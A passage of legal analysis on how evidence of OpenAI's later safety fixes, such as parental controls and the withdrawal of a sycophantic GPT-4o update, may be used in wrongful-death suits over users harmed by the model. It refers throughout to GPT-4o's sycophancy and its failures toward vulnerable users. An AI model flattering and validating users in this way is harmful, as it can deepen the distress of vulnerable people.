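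The Raines plead both strict liability and negligence, so a judge could admit evidence of the parental controls and tell jurors to consider it only for the strict liability claims. Jurors may find that instruction difficult to follow. The federal rule also excludes later fixes as proof of a product defect, so the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, which is suing in federal court, may be unable to use evidence that the Adams estate can use in California's courts. Both sets of rules allow such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if OpenAI disputes it.

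The rule covers only precautions taken after the harm. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025, after Adam died but more than two months before Alice Carrier did. Her mother's lawyers can therefore argue that the rule doesn't stop them from using the withdrawal to prove negligence. Mathias Habib died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and started age prediction. In his case, OpenAI is likely to cite those measures itself as evidence that it took care.

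Some fixes are better evidence than others that OpenAI could have built a safer GPT-4o in 2024. Break reminders, quiet hours and linked accounts use ordinary software that other companies already had, so OpenAI could hardly say that it didn't know how to build them. It has a better argument that its improved replies about psychosis were not ready in time for the launch, because they relied on a new standard and new tests developed with clinicians.

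None of these changes shows what OpenAI's executives knew in May 2024, because the company could have learned of the danger in 2025 and fixed it that year. But OpenAI had already described GPT-4o's failures in public when it brought the model back in August 2025. A paying user harmed by GPT-4o after that date could argue that OpenAI knew of the danger when it supplied the model, without evidence about the original launch. That argument would not apply to Adam and Alice, who had both died before then.
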